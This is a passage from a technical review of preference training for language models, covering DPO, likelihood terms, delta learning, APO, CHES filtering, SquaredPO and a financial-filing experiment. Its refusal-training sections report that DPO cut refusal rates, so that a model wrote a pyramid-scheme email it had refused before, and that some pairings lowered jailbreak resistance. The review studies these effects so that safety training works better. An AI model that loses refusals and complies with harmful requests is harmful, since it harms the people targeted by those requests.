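| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Average headings written afterwards |
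| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

If more headings count as better, the model was already better than the three-heading answers, and imitating them made it worse. With DPO, the model learned that more headings are preferable, although no answer in the data had more than three. But it then added far too many. In one answer to a maths question, the heading count rose from 5 to 89 because the model put nearly every word in bold.

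DPO's loss falls whenever three-heading answers become more likely relative to two-heading ones. Learning to add headings in general has this effect, and the loss has no term that favours stopping at three or any other number. SFT on three-heading answers trains the model to write three headings, which is fewer than it already wrote.

A simple model suggests what a mixture would do. Suppose the number of headings is the only thing that varies between answers, and the policy draws it from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with mean μ. Training can change only μ, which starts at 5.9. The DPO margin for three headings over two is then m = β log(μ/5.9), which grows with μ without limit. The probability of exactly three headings is highest at μ = 3. With a likelihood term of weight α, the two pushes balance at

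$$\mu = 3 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,\sigma(-m)$$

The balance point is three headings plus an excess that shrinks as α grows. The table gives the solutions for β = 0.1.

| Likelihood term's strength relative to DPO at the start | Average headings at the optimum |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | No limit |
| 3% | 33 |
| 10% | 13 |
| 34% | 5.9 |
| 150% | 3.7 |

Any positive weight on the likelihood term stops the runaway growth in headings, but a term stronger than about a third of DPO's initial push makes the language model use fewer headings than it did before training. The exact numbers mean little, because real answers differ in many ways besides the number of headings. SFT on nine-heading answers also overshot, reaching 24.6 headings, which this simplified model cannot explain.

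### How good the chosen responses need to be

To test delta learning at scale, Geng and colleagues simplified Tülu 3, an open recipe for turning Llama 3.1 into a chat model. In the original recipe, models of up to 72 billion parameters answer about 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scores the answers, at a cost of roughly $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used no judge. They took every chosen response from one small model and every rejected response from the next smaller model in its family. The averages cover 11 benchmarks.

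| Chosen responses from | Rejected responses from | Chosen model's own average | Tülu-3-8B-SFT after DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No DPO | – | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The best small pair matched the original data. Its score is the best of five random seeds, but the Tülu 3 developers also picked the best of several. More importantly, Qwen 2.5 3B is weak only on average. It scores 63.1 on MATH, twice the starting model's 31.2, so some of the improvement there may be ordinary learning from a better teacher. The 1.5B model provides cleaner evidence on some tasks. It scores 66.2 on GSM8K and 44.2 on IFEval, well below the starting model's 76.0 and 71.3, yet training on its responses raised the starting model's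 scores to 79.8 and 72.5.

Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Results after DPO improved as the rating gap between chosen and rejected responses widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Chosen responses from the 1.5B model, which was far weaker than the model being trained, gave a smaller gain than expected from their rating gap. Once the model that wrote the chosen responses was about as good as the one being trained, using a better one added little.

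By contrast, SFT on the same responses helped only when the model that wrote them was stronger than Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and the gain kept rising with that model's strength. But SFT on the 72B model's responses still improved performance less than DPO with the 3B model's responses as chosen. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already learned from strong examples, so further imitation may have had little to add.

Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse under DPO. In both, the chosen responses came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 14B and 32B models. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this likelihood displacement is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour. These pairs look like the best case for a likelihood term, since imitating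 the 72B model helped the same starting model, but Geng and colleagues did not test one.

Theory also supports including better responses in the data. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a DPO step raises a response's probability if the response wins its comparisons more often than the current policy implies, and lowers it if the response wins less often. In this analysis, a response that appears in no pair receives no update, so training on weak pairs cannot teach the policy about strong answers. Delta learning can improve a model beyond its data only because similar responses share weights in a real network, an effect that Kim and colleagues also observe in their experiments.

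### Why two weak teachers can improve a better student

Geng and colleagues prove that delta learning works in a small classification problem. Each input is a random list of d numbers, which belongs to one of two classes depending on its side of a plane. A model is a direction in the same space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the correct one, θ*. Two teachers label each input. Training makes the better teacher's label more probable and the worse teacher's less probable, which on average moves the student along

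$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

Here θ_c is the better teacher's direction and θ_r is the worse teacher's. Because θ_c points closer to θ*, the difference θ_c − θ_r points partly towards θ*, even if both teachers are poor. The difference also contains errors, but in a space with many dimensions these rarely line up with the student's own errors, and they do little harm if training stops early enough. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student once the number of dimensions, d, exceeds 2,000.

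The guaranteed improvement can be tiny. If the three models' errors are unrelated, the student can reach at most about 80.2% accuracy along this direction. In the same setting, imitating the 70% teacher by training on its labels alone initially raises the student to about 82%, because two models with different errors partly correct each other. The student then declines towards 70% as it comes to resemble the teacher.

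By this reasoning, light or brief imitation could be harmless even when the chosen responses are weaker than the model. The harm comes from imitating too much, or from errors that the teacher and student share. Language models trained on similar text probably share many errors, which may be why SFT did so much damage in the Llama experiments.

### Olmo 3: imitation that has stopped helping

*Olmo 3* (2025) uses delta learning to train Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of a family of open models. The team first fine-tuned the model on about 2.3 million examples with long reasoning. They found that further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B "outright hurts" the fine-tuned model. Instead, they paired those responses with much worse ones from Qwen3 0.6B and ran DPO on 200,000 prompts.

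Qwen3 32B is a strong model in this comparison, scoring higher than the fine-tuned 32B Olmo model on 15 of the 17 benchmarks in the report. The Olmo team's explanation is that their model was close to the limit of what it could learn by imitation. Comparing benchmark scores is therefore not enough to decide whether a likelihood term suits a dataset. A short SFT run on the chosen responses is a more direct check. If it lowers the model's scores, the likelihood term will probably also push the model toward worse performance.

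DPO raised the 32B model's scores on 14 of the 17 benchmarks. LiveCodeBench, a coding test, went from 75.8 to 81.9, and the length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 went from 69.1 to 78.6. But a large gap in reasoning quality evidently doesn't improve every skill. Scores on both tests of precise instruction following declined, with IFEval falling from 83.9 to 80.6, and the 7B model showed the same pattern.

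*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) confirms that delta learning works on reasoning problems with checkable answers. Using a larger model to write the chosen responses widens the quality gap within individual pairs, and the paper attributes gains outside the training domain to this wider gap.

A drop in scores after DPO can have causes other than the preference pairs. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, with DPO on the Olmo 3 pairs. The model then scored below its SFT checkpoint, although the same recipe did not lower the scores of an ordinary dense model. The team suspected the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the experts. With these on, DPO changed the top expert for 54% of tokens, compared with 5% when they were off. A likelihood term would not have directly addressed that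 problem.

### What else the model learns from the pairs

A chosen response can be better than the rejected one and still contain errors. In one of Geng and colleagues' examples, the chosen response, from Qwen 2.5 3B, places the first modern human settlement in Europe in the Levant. The rejected response is vaguer and also wrong, so the label is reasonable. But SFT trains the model on every token of the chosen response, including the false claim. DPO can also raise the claim's probability, though less persistently than a likelihood term. Geng and colleagues did not measure how often such errors carry over to the trained model.

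DPO on the Qwen 3B pairs lowered the model's score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suspect this is because Qwen 3B resists jailbreaks less well than Qwen 1.5B, so the pairs favoured the less resistant model. This can't be the whole explanation, since the larger Llama model resists jailbreaks better than the smaller one, and DPO on the Llama pairs still lowered the score to 82.0. Imitating the chosen responses wouldn't help, because both models that wrote them are easier to jailbreak than the model being trained.

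Style can mislead DPO even more easily. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, consider a feature, such as bullet points, that appears in a share p_c of the chosen model's responses and a share p_r of the rejected model's. If the models write independently, someone who looks only at this feature can pick the chosen response with accuracy

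$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert$$

With shares of 80% and 30%, the accuracy is 75%. When the same two models write every pair, the clue always points the same way, so more data does not remove it. DPO can then lower its loss by exaggerating the clue, much as it did with the bold headings.

Curci and colleagues found strong clues of this kind. Responses from Qwen3-4B were longer than those from Qwen3-0.6B in 82% of pairs. For maths answers from another pair of models, formatting features alone separated chosen from rejected responses almost perfectly. When they trained a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on pairs from single model pairings, its average score over four benchmarks fell by 0.14 points. Training on the original data, which came from many models and a judge, raised it by 4.80 points.

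This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' result on the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2, where one Qwen pairing matched the original data (55.0 against 54.8). The models, the pairings and the amount of tuning all differ, so it is unclear which result is more typical. Curci and colleagues didn't test whether removing the style clues restored performance. They found that drawing responses from nine models, without a judge, improved the average for three of four trained models, though the average remained well below that with judged data.

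A likelihood term would pull the model towards the rate of bullet points or headings in the chosen responses. This could limit how much the model exaggerates a style clue, but it would not remove the clue and would still change the model's style for no good reason.

### Anchored Preference Optimization

Anchored Preference Optimization, the source of the two APO losses in TRL, involves deciding in advance whether the chosen responses should become more or less probable. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe a model whose answers usually deserve 9 out of 10, trained on chosen responses that deserve 8 and rejected ones that deserve 6. The risk is the same as in the earlier example where the unlabelled response was the best. They estimate that a model weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen responses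 in UltraFeedback.

With ρ again for β times a response's log-ratio to the reference policy, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(\rho_c) + \sigma(\rho_r), \qquad L_{\text{down}} = \sigma(\rho_c) - \sigma(\rho_c - \rho_r)$$

APO-zero, which raises the probability of the chosen response, pushes hardest at the start of training and more weakly as the probabilities move away from the reference policy's. APO-down, which lowers that probability, has no net effect on the chosen response at the start because the two parts of its loss cancel. The net push becomes downward as the gap between the chosen and rejected responses grows.

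In the invented pair from the first section, the chosen log-probability has fallen by 4 and the rejected one by 12. APO-zero would push the chosen response's likelihood up with strength 0.024, while APO-down would push it down with strength 0.003. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also regard DPO with a likelihood term as a form of anchoring, but one that can only push the chosen response's likelihood up.

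They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on several sets of pairs built from the same 32,000 prompts. The table shows the change in accuracy, averaged over 18 checkpoints, on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers.

| Source of the pairs | Chosen responses compared with the model | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback's original responses | Mostly worse | −0.7 / +2.9 | −2.0 / +1.3 | +0.6 / +3.5 |
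| Two samples from the model, ranked by GPT-4-turbo | Slightly better | +0.6 / +2.7 | 0.0 / +2.2 | +1.6 / +3.1 |
| The model's answer, and GPT-4-turbo's revision of it | Better | −1.7 / +2.8 | +2.9 / +4.4 | −5.2 / −3.6 |

When most chosen responses were weaker than the model's own, APO-down, which lowers their likelihood, beat APO-zero, which raises it, by more than 2 points on both versions of the test. With GPT-4-turbo's revisions as the chosen responses, APO-zero won by about 8 points. This is the closest measured evidence that raising the likelihood of weak chosen responses does harm within a contrastive loss, although APO-zero is not the same as DPO with a likelihood term. It is less clear which method is better when the chosen responses are only slightly better than the model's usual output. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero in that case, and its best checkpoint scored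 higher, but APO-down scored higher on average.

Their SFT runs also show how imitation can affect length. After SFT on UltraFeedback's chosen responses, the model's AlpacaEval 2 answers grew by about 12,700 characters, and its length-controlled score fell by 22 points. After SFT on its own preferred samples, answers grew by only 156 characters. The model can't have copied the extra length, because training cut every response at 512 tokens, or roughly 2,000 characters. It probably learned from the cut-off responses not to stop. A likelihood term on the same text would carry the same risk, so it is worth checking how many chosen responses a length limit truncates.

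In a fourth dataset, GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen responses from scratch and Llama wrote the rejected ones. DPO lowered accuracy by 6.9 and 4.4 points on the two versions, while SFT on the chosen responses raised it by 0.5 and 2.7, the reverse of the pattern in delta learning. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute the drop under DPO to the many irrelevant differences between the two models' answers, which DPO exploits.

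Real datasets often mix pairs of all these kinds. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest scoring the responses with a reward model before training and choosing the APO version for each pair. One could also use these scores to apply a likelihood term only where the chosen response scores higher than a fresh answer from the model.

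## Refusal training: the term compared with filtering the data

Preference training can make a model less safe even when the data is meant to make it safer. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse harmful requests, and both ended up refusing far less often. Adding the likelihood term prevented the drop, but discarding the pairs whose two responses were most similar worked even better.

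### How the refusals disappeared

The two models were Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, small chat models from 2024 that already refused most harmful requests. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one response was a refusal, it became the chosen response. If both had the same label, a separate reward model picked the chosen response. This gave about 370 training pairs per model.

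After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. One training prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama had refused it twice, but after training it wrote the email.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs gave no signal about whether to refuse, only about which wording to prefer. The reward model's choices weren't the cause, since breaking ties at random led to similar results.

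### Why pushing down one refusal can lower others

Training a model to prefer one refusal to another is like training it to prefer "No" to "Never", which can make "Yes" more likely. A language model summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. Every token has its own list, the unembedding. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results gives the token's logit.

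Suppose one of these numbers measures how affirmative a token is. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected one's. When "No" is chosen over "Never", that difference is −1 − (−2) = +1, which points towards "Yes". The table shows what happens if the embedding moves by one unit. All the values are invented.

| Token | Affirmative value | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
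| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No (chosen) | −1 | 80% | −1 | 51% |
| Never (rejected) | −2 | 10% | −2 | 2% |
| Yes | +1 | 10% | +1 | 47% |

The DPO loss has fallen because "No" is now 22 times as likely as "Never", up from 8 times, but nearly half the probability has moved to the opposite answer.

In a real model, training also changes the unembeddings, which directly favours the chosen token but doesn't always stop its probability from falling. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", each one token long, the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Displacement therefore doesn't require long responses or a large dataset.

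### The CHES score

For longer responses, the analysis leads to a measure of how similar the two responses look to the model, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_c be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and H_r the same sum for the rejected response. Then

$$\text{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

The score is high when the rejected response's sum extends further in the direction of the chosen response's sum than the chosen sum itself does. With H_c = (3, 1), a rejected sum of (4, 0) gives 12 − 10 = 2, while (1, 2) gives 5 − 10 = −5, so the first pair should cause more displacement. The formula has the same form as the earlier condition for the chosen response's likelihood to fall, g_c · g_r > ‖g_c‖², with embeddings in place of gradients.

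Razin and colleagues' score is an approximation that treats the hidden embeddings as if training could adjust each one freely. Their exact expression gives every combination of token positions a coefficient between −2 and 2, but the score sets them all to 1 because more than 69% were positive on average. The simplified score needs only one pass of the data through the model, with no training.

To test it, they took 512 UltraFeedback pairs at each of five score levels and trained a separate model on each set. The chosen responses' log-probability fell more at higher scores and rose on the lowest-scoring pairs. Edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other) did not predict the result, although Pal and colleagues had linked it to displacement in their work on DPO-Positive.

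A longer rejected response also tends to raise the score, because hidden embeddings from different responses nearly always point in broadly similar directions. For the refusal data, Razin and colleagues therefore replaced the sums with averages over tokens.

### Filtering compared with the term

They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores, about 18 pairs per model. They also tried DPO with the likelihood term on all the pairs, and plain DPO on "gold" pairs, in which people had labelled the chosen response as a refusal and the rejected one as a non-refusal. The last two columns give the average change in the chosen responses' log-probability.

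| Training | Refusal rate on training prompts | Change, Gemma | Change, Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80.5% (Gemma), 74.4% (Llama) | – | – |
| DPO | 54.8% (Gemma), 33.4% (Llama) | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with the likelihood term | No drop | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | Higher than with the term | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO on the gold pairs | No drop | +54.6 | +24.9 |

Filtering gave higher refusal rates than the likelihood term, even though the chosen responses became less likely. A fall of 27.7 in log-probability makes a response about a trillion times less likely. The model could still refuse more often because a refusal can be worded in many ways, and the chosen response was only one of them. The chosen response's log-probability was therefore a poor guide to how often the model refused.

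Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate again. The filter mainly removed pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals, and training on either kind alone reduced refusals as much as training on the full dataset. Here, the judge's labels could have identified these pairs without a similarity score. CHES would be more useful where responses have no such labels, but Razin and colleagues leave testing its value on general instruction data to future work.

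The experiment is small, and it measures only refusals of unsafe prompts. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score, so the results don't show which remedy best preserves helpfulness.

### Why the term can offset displacement and still do worse

Razin and colleagues also prove that the likelihood term counteracts displacement. For a single pair, as in the earlier formula for a small training step, it adds α‖g_c‖², which is never negative, to the rate at which the chosen log-probability changes. The chosen responses in the table also became more likely with the term. But the result applies to one specific response, and the refusal rate depends on everything the model might write.

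The effect on the rejected response helps to explain the gap. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show that each response's change depends on the other's gradient, which they call gradient entanglement. The earlier formula gives the change for the chosen response. With b again for DPO's push, βσ(−m), the rejected log-probability changes in proportion to

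$$(b+\alpha)\,g_c\cdot g_r - b\,\lVert g_r\rVert^2$$

When the two gradients point in similar directions, the likelihood term raises the likelihood of the rejected response too. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response had the larger gradient, so the example below uses ‖g_c‖² = 1, ‖g_r‖² = 1.5 and g_c · g_r = 1.2. The changes below are in units of b times the learning rate.

| α relative to b | Change, chosen | Change, rejected |
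| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| 0.22 | +0.02 | −0.04 |
| 0.5 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| 1 | +0.80 | +0.90 |

The chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely only if α is between 0.20b and 0.25b. A larger α makes both more likely, and at α = b the rejected response gains more than the chosen one.

If both responses are refusals, making both more likely is good, which would explain how the term prevented the drop in refusals. If both are harmful answers, the same update trains the model to comply. The likelihood term makes this worse because it directly trains the model to imitate whichever harmful answer the reward model scored higher.

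Such pairs were probably common. If Llama's sampled responses had the same 74.4% refusal rate as the model before training, and more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, at least 21% must have contained two non-refusals. Filtering would have removed most of these, which may be why it beat the term. A run with the term on the filtered pairs would help to separate the two effects, but the experiments didn't include one.

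Entanglement can also make rejected responses more likely without a likelihood term. When Yuan and colleagues trained models on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected summaries both tended to rise for Mistral 7B and fall for Llama-3 8B. A rise for rejected responses is a concern in safety training, where the rejected response may be one the model should never write.

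The paper attributes large inner products between the two responses' gradients to tokens that the responses share. The gradients can overlap strongly over whole responses even when they barely overlap, or point in opposite directions, at individual tokens. The paper therefore suggests either normalising the two gradients or masking the loss to a sparse set of tokens.

### The squeezing effect

Another explanation for displacement is what Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call the squeezing effect. They found that when training pushes down a response that is already unlikely, most of the freed probability goes to whatever the model already favours. The invented example below gives each of four responses its own logit and takes one large step.

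| | A (unlabelled) | B (chosen) | C (unlabelled) | D (rejected) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 70% | 20% | 9% | 1% |
| After pushing D down | 80% | 14% | 6% | 0.2% |
| After pushing D down and B up | 52% | 41% | 7% | 0.3% |

Pushing D down raises the logit of every other response in proportion to that response's own probability. A gains so much that B and C lose probability, although nothing pushed them down directly. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* uses this effect to explain why running off-policy DPO for too long makes even the desired responses less likely.

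The last row shows a problem with that explanation. DPO also pushes the chosen response up, and in this example the two pushes on A cancel. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen response can never lose probability in the setting Ren and Sutherland analysed, where each response is one token and the hidden embedding stays fixed. Squeezing alone therefore doesn't account for displacement, and a fuller explanation has to include changes in the hidden embeddings. Squeezing also seems a less natural explanation for the refusal experiment, because the model sampled the rejected responses itself and they were unlikely to contain many improbable tokens.

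Later work builds on the idea. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies vision-language models, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", pairs whose loss is already small but whose rejected response still contributes a disproportionately large gradient. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO and defines a score that can identify harmful tokens before an update.

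*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (March 2026) proposes a remedy that changes the optimiser rather than the loss. It attributes squeezing to updates that grow rapidly in directions where the loss has high curvature. Sharpness-aware minimisation favours flatter regions of the loss, and the paper's theory predicts that this reduces squeezing.

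### SquaredPO: a loss designed to resist displacement

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, change the penalty from which DPO derives its loss. They consider penalties that average a function f(t) over the reference policy's responses, where t is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The KL penalty corresponds to f(t) = t log t.

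They prove that the DPO loss stays the same if the penalty covers only the labelled responses. Nothing then keeps the unlabelled responses near their reference probabilities. If some unlabelled response has at least as high a reward as the labelled ones, an optimal policy for this narrower penalty gives each labelled response at most c times its reference probability, where c is the value of t that minimises f. For DPO, c is 0.37, so even the chosen response loses at least 63% of its reference probability. For χPO, Huang and colleagues' method, c is 0.57.

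Avoiding this forced loss requires a c of at least 1. SquaredPO meets the requirement with f(t) = ½(log t)², which is smallest at t = 1. Its margin is

$$m = \beta\left(\frac{\log t_c}{t_c} - \frac{\log t_r}{t_r}\right)$$

Dividing by t makes β effectively larger for a response that has lost probability. If the chosen response is 55 times less likely than under the reference policy, its effective β is 55 times higher. The policy also doesn't have to move as far to reach a given margin. With β = 0.01 and the chosen response unchanged, SquaredPO reaches a margin of 2.2 once the rejected log-probability has fallen by 4, while DPO would need a fall of about 220.

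Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR for up to four epochs. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those of the starting model, giving these win rates in per cent.

| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 48.9 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 48.3 | 51.0 |

Under DPO, 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with only 4.21% under SquaredPO. For a small Qwen2 model trained on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.57% under DPO and 1.64% under SquaredPO. Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but by smaller amounts.

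SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline over long training, but it hardly improved on the starting model. After one epoch, the usual duration of a DPO run, it scored about the same as DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (29.2% against 29.6%, controlling for response length). All the runs used β = 0.01, and a larger β might have prevented DPO's decline too. The condition on c is necessary to prevent displacement, but Pipano and colleagues have not shown that it is sufficient. They compared SquaredPO only with DPO and χPO, so it is unclear whether SquaredPO would beat a likelihood term or prevent the loss of refusals.

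### When a falling chosen probability is harmless

DPO often improves chat models even though their chosen responses become less likely, so Razin and colleagues suggest that this displacement is often benign in general instruction following. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" in a single-token experiment, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03. But the tokens that gained most were variants such as lowercase "yes", so someone reading the model's answers would hardly notice a change.

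A fall in the likelihood of chosen responses is more dangerous when few responses are acceptable. Most maths problems have one correct answer, so nearly all the probability that correct solutions lose goes to wrong ones. Many different refusals are acceptable for an unsafe request, but if training makes refusals in general less likely, compliance becomes more likely.

Whether the chosen response should become more likely also depends on its source. Yuan and colleagues point out that in distillation, or when people wrote the chosen solutions to maths and coding problems, the chosen response is what the model should learn to produce, so its probability should at least not fall. When both responses are sampled from the model being trained, as in the refusal data, it is unclear whether the chosen one should become more likely. For such data, counting refusals among fresh answers to held-out unsafe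 prompts is a more reliable check than the chosen log-probability.

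## Financial-filing tasks: skills missing from the preference data

The likelihood term trains the model only on the chosen responses, so it doesn't directly protect skills that the preference data don't exercise. In an experiment on company filings, a small model trained with a strong likelihood term kept its chosen responses about as likely as before, but lost 30 points of accuracy on a task missing from the pairs. The experiment had no run without the term, so we can't tell whether the term caused, reduced or did not affect the drop. Adding text from outside the pairs to the training, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT in 2022, is a more direct way to protect such skills.

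### The experiment

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. The model first went through fine-tuning on 862 synthetic examples about the reports that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. It then trained on 549 preference pairs of two kinds:

- In 378 style pairs, the chosen response is an analysis of about 200 words. The rejected one is a version cut to about half that length, without the numbers, dates and section references.
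- In 171 tool-call pairs, both responses are short commands to a software tool, and the rejected one names the wrong tool.

The tests cover three tasks, each with 160 questions and an exact output format. In extraction, the model copies a company's stock symbol, the section and the filing date into JSON. In tool calling, it writes a tool call in JSON. In routing, it sorts a question into one of five categories by replying with only a label, such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE. Of the three tasks, only tool calling appears in the preference pairs.

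The loss divides both the DPO log-ratios and the likelihood term by response length, with β = 0.5 and a mixing weight of 0.5. By the earlier conversion, the likelihood term starts twice as strong as DPO, and on a pair with a margin of 3 it is 21 times as strong. In Pang and colleagues' maths recipe, the likelihood term starts about a tenth as strong as DPO. Training changed only small LoRA adapters in 8 of the model's 32 layers and lasted 180 steps, or about 2.6 passes over the pairs. Yuan repeated the training with eight random seeds.

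A small test can miss a real drop in a skill, so finding no significant drop doesn't prove that the skill survived. Under an equivalence test, a skill counts as preserved only if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within a tolerance fixed in advance, here 5 points either way. Yuan required this of two intervals, one across seeds and one across questions, and also required at least seven of the eight seeds to stay within 5 points.

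| Task | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Change (points) | 90% interval across questions | Preserved within 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −1.80 to +0.86 | Yes |
| Tool calls | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −5.31 to −1.95 | Not shown |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −34.92 to −25.47 | No |

Tool calls missed the criterion because the interval across questions extends just past −5. Most of the new tool-call errors were wrong stock symbols rather than wrong tools. On routing, where always giving the same label would score 20%, the best seed lost 17 points and the worst lost 45.

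### What happened to the probabilities

By the end of training, the average log-probability per token had risen by only 0.05 for the chosen responses and fallen by 14.2 for the rejected ones, which makes each rejected token more than a million times less likely on average. Suppressing the rejected responses therefore accounts for over 96% of the margin, which reached about 7. Held-out pairs had almost the same margin, so the model had not simply memorised the training pairs.

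The log-probability per token of the correct answers to the test questions was less stable, falling by 0.15 on extraction, 1.04 on tool calls and 1.47 on routing. Correct answers outside the preference pairs can therefore lose probability while the chosen responses hold steady, and monitoring only the chosen log-probability during training would miss this.

The size of the fall in the correct answer's log-probability predicts the loss of accuracy poorly. Tool calls lost about 70% as much log-probability as routing but only 12% as much accuracy. Accuracy depends on whether a wrong answer becomes more probable than the correct one. On extraction, Yuan also measured answers with the wrong section or stock symbol, and their log-probability fell two to three and a half times as much as the correct answer's. The squeezing effect may have helped the correct answers here by moving probability to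 names and terms they share with the training pairs.

The margins depend on the precision of the model's weights. Training used weights compressed to four bits. With the same adapters on the uncompressed model, the final margin was about 3 instead of 7.

### When the damage happened

The table shows routing results averaged over the eight seeds at several points in training. An invalid answer doesn't begin with any of the five labels, and a wrong label is a valid one that doesn't fit the question.

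| Training step | Average margin | Correct (%) | Invalid answer (%) | Wrong label (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.75 | 85.2 | 0.1 | 14.8 |
| 24–30 | 1.1 | 81.6 | 0.7 | 17.7 |
| 84–98 | 3.1 | 58.7 | 19.6 | 21.7 |
| 112–138 | 5.1 | 62.6 | 13.3 | 24.1 |
| 180 | 6.7 | 63.6 | 10.6 | 25.8 |

The largest drop came between margins of about 1 and 3. The invalid answers at that stage were invented labels in the right style, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. Invalid answers later became less common, but the model chose the wrong label more and more often. A test at the end of training would show the lower accuracy but miss the peak in invalid answers.

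A growing margin doesn't explain the damage well. Accuracy had already fallen by 8.6 points at step 20, when the margin was below 1, and it rose slightly as the margin grew from 3.1 to 6.7. Yuan notes that the constant learning rate, with no warm-up, may explain some of the early drop in accuracy.

### Predictions that failed

Yuan fixed the analysis plan after pilot runs with two seeds and before running the other six. The conclusions are the same using those six seeds alone, with an average routing loss of 32.5 points. The routing result contradicts the plan's main hypothesis that all three skills would survive.

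The plan also included a prediction that style pairs would have larger margins than tool-call pairs at every checkpoint on held-out data. This was true at two of four checkpoints with compressed weights and at none with uncompressed weights. The prediction is relevant to Yuan's tentative explanation for the routing loss, that pressure towards long analytical prose did the most damage to the task with the shortest answers. That explanation is still possible because style pairs are more numerous and contribute more to the total margin, but three tasks are too few to test it.

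In the pilot, an overly strict scoring rule made extraction accuracy appear to fall to 55% midway through training. Nearly all the apparent errors were answers such as "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Counting these as correct raised the score to 98.1%. The main runs used the new rule.

The pattern could also depend on when the model learned each skill. The fine-tuning data contained 276 tool calls and 130 routing labels, but nothing in the extraction format. The model could probably extract fields before this fine-tuning, whereas it may have learned the five routing labels from those 130 examples, and preference training gave it no further practice with them. The experiment can't separate this explanation from the one about style.

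### Why the study can't blame or credit the term

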